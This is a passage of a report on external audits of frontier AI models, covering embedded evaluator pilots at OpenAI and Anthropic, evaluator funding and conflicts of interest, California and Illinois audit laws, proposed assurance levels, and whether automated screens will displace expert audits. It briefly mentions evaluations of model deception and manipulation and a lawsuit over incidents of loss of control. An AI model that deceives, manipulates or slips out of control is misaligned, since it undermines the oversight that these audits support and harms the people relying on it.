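The projects are fairly short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Transluce's task is especially relevant to displacement because it is new work that automated testing has created for outside experts. Its staff will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

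Critics say OpenAI has not kept its September pledge. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that their access fell short of the pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

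Under these arrangements, outside experts are doing more at two developers than they were a year earlier, but this doesn't show how the hours internal experts spend on each model have changed. The arrangements also began under unusual pressure, and OpenAI calls its own a pilot. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions.

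### Who pays the evaluators

The supply of outside experts depends on money as well as access. METR told NPR that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. But it uses their products for free, and acknowledges that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on friendly terms with the companies. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies as part of a business relationship.

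New organisations that promote independent audits are still small. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that one of them, Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, who may want more scrutiny of their employers but could also create conflicts of interest.

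Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, paid for mainly by developers, that would choose and pay the assessors. This would prevent a developer from hiring only lenient auditors. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding. A fund would make human audits easier to sustain, but it could also pay for automated ones, so its rules would have to specify the kind of work it covers.

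Customers and insurers could also increase demand for audits. Brundage expects that large businesses may require an audit before they rely on an AI model, and that insurers may require one before they cover the risk. Lawsuits could have a similar effect. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. An insurer might accept an automated audit for ordinary business risks if past claims showed that the audit's results predicted losses, but no such record exists for catastrophic risks.

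### Human judgement or only an independent body

A rule that requires an independent audit may require little human work. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies voluntarily pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. An outside organisation that ran mostly automated tests could fit that wording.

California has gone further in regulating evaluators. In autumn 2026 the governor signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators. As Jefferson Public Radio describes them, the laws cover who does the work but not how much of it people must do themselves. The governor also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November, whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to admit embedded evaluators and whether the state should define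 an adequate audit. A requirement for embedded evaluators would be hard to meet without people. A definition of an adequate audit could require expert examination or allow automated tests to replace it.

The same question applies to Illinois SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. A developer may release several models in a year, so automated screens could also displace expert audits of models released between the annual audits.

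Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. If the law requires only that an independent body do the assessment, the minimum will probably be an automated test with a short human review. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, sees the danger in weak rules, which would let companies test for show.

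*Frontier AI Auditing* describes in more detail what a rule could require. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Duration | Work that software can largely do | Work that needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Run tests for dangerous capabilities | Interview key staff and review documents |
| 2 | At least several months | Repeat a sample of the developer's own tests | Interview staff across the company and compare practice with policy |
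| 3 | Several years | Monitor models, releases and computing continuously | Review major decisions as they happen |
| 4 | Continuous | Verify hardware and tamper-evident records | Carry out unannounced inspections with several independent teams |

Software and people both do more at each higher level. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says and would probably miss deliberate concealment. At level 4, the audit is meant to detect even a determined attempt to deceive. According to the paper, level 1 is achievable now, and levels 3 and 4 might be ready during 2027 if large investments begin soon. METR's work at Anthropic resembles level 2 in its length and interviews, although the limits on access and publication make it hard to classify.

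### Triage, replacement or more audits of both kinds

Developers could use automated screens for triage or to replace expert audits, or they could expand both automated testing and expert auditing. Suppose a developer now releases ten models a year and experts spend 200 hours auditing each, but it will soon release 40 a year.

| | Now | Triage | Replacement | More of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models released | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
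| Models that experts audit | 10 | 12 | 0 | 20 |
| Hours per audited model | 200 | 200 | none | 250 |
| Total expert hours | 2,000 | 2,400 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Expert hours per released model | 200 | 60 | 0 | 125 |

Expert hours per released model fall in every case, so a decline in that figure is poor evidence of replacement. Total hours are more informative, but they rise under both triage and a broader expansion. To distinguish between those two, we would need to know how developers choose which models experts examine.

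Under triage, developers would publish the scores that lead to an expert audit and the share of models that reach them. A careful developer would also send experts some of the models that the screen clears, because otherwise the screen would replace expert audits for most releases.

Automated screens would probably begin to replace expert audits quietly. Developers might let the pilots at OpenAI lapse, give evaluators less time, or stop reporting expert findings in the safety documents they publish with new models. Regulators might accept reports that contain only automated results. Outsiders could struggle to notice the loss if an independent organisation still signed each report but its staff no longer examined the models.

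If expert audits and automated screens were both growing, evaluators would hire more people, stay inside companies after the pilots ended and gain access to more of the development process. They would also publish disagreements with developers, as METR has done. The number of automated tests would rise too, so an increase in automated tests alone would not be a sign of displacement.

For the most capable models at Anthropic and OpenAI, the arrangements made since September 2026 suggest that the use of both automated screens and expert audits will grow. For smaller models and slightly altered versions, screens are more likely to triage models for expert audits or replace the audits, because existing frameworks already let developers skip some expert checks when a model resembles an earlier one. A serious incident could increase the demand for experts, while a long period without one could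 make their work look unnecessary, even if the screens were missing faults that had not yet caused harm.

Outsiders could follow these changes more easily if evaluators always disclosed how much time and access they had. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard, evaluators disclose these details and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio was following it when it disclosed how little time it had with Astra. Similar disclosures for each new model would show whether outside experts were getting more or less time, but a full account would also require developers to publish their own staff's hours.
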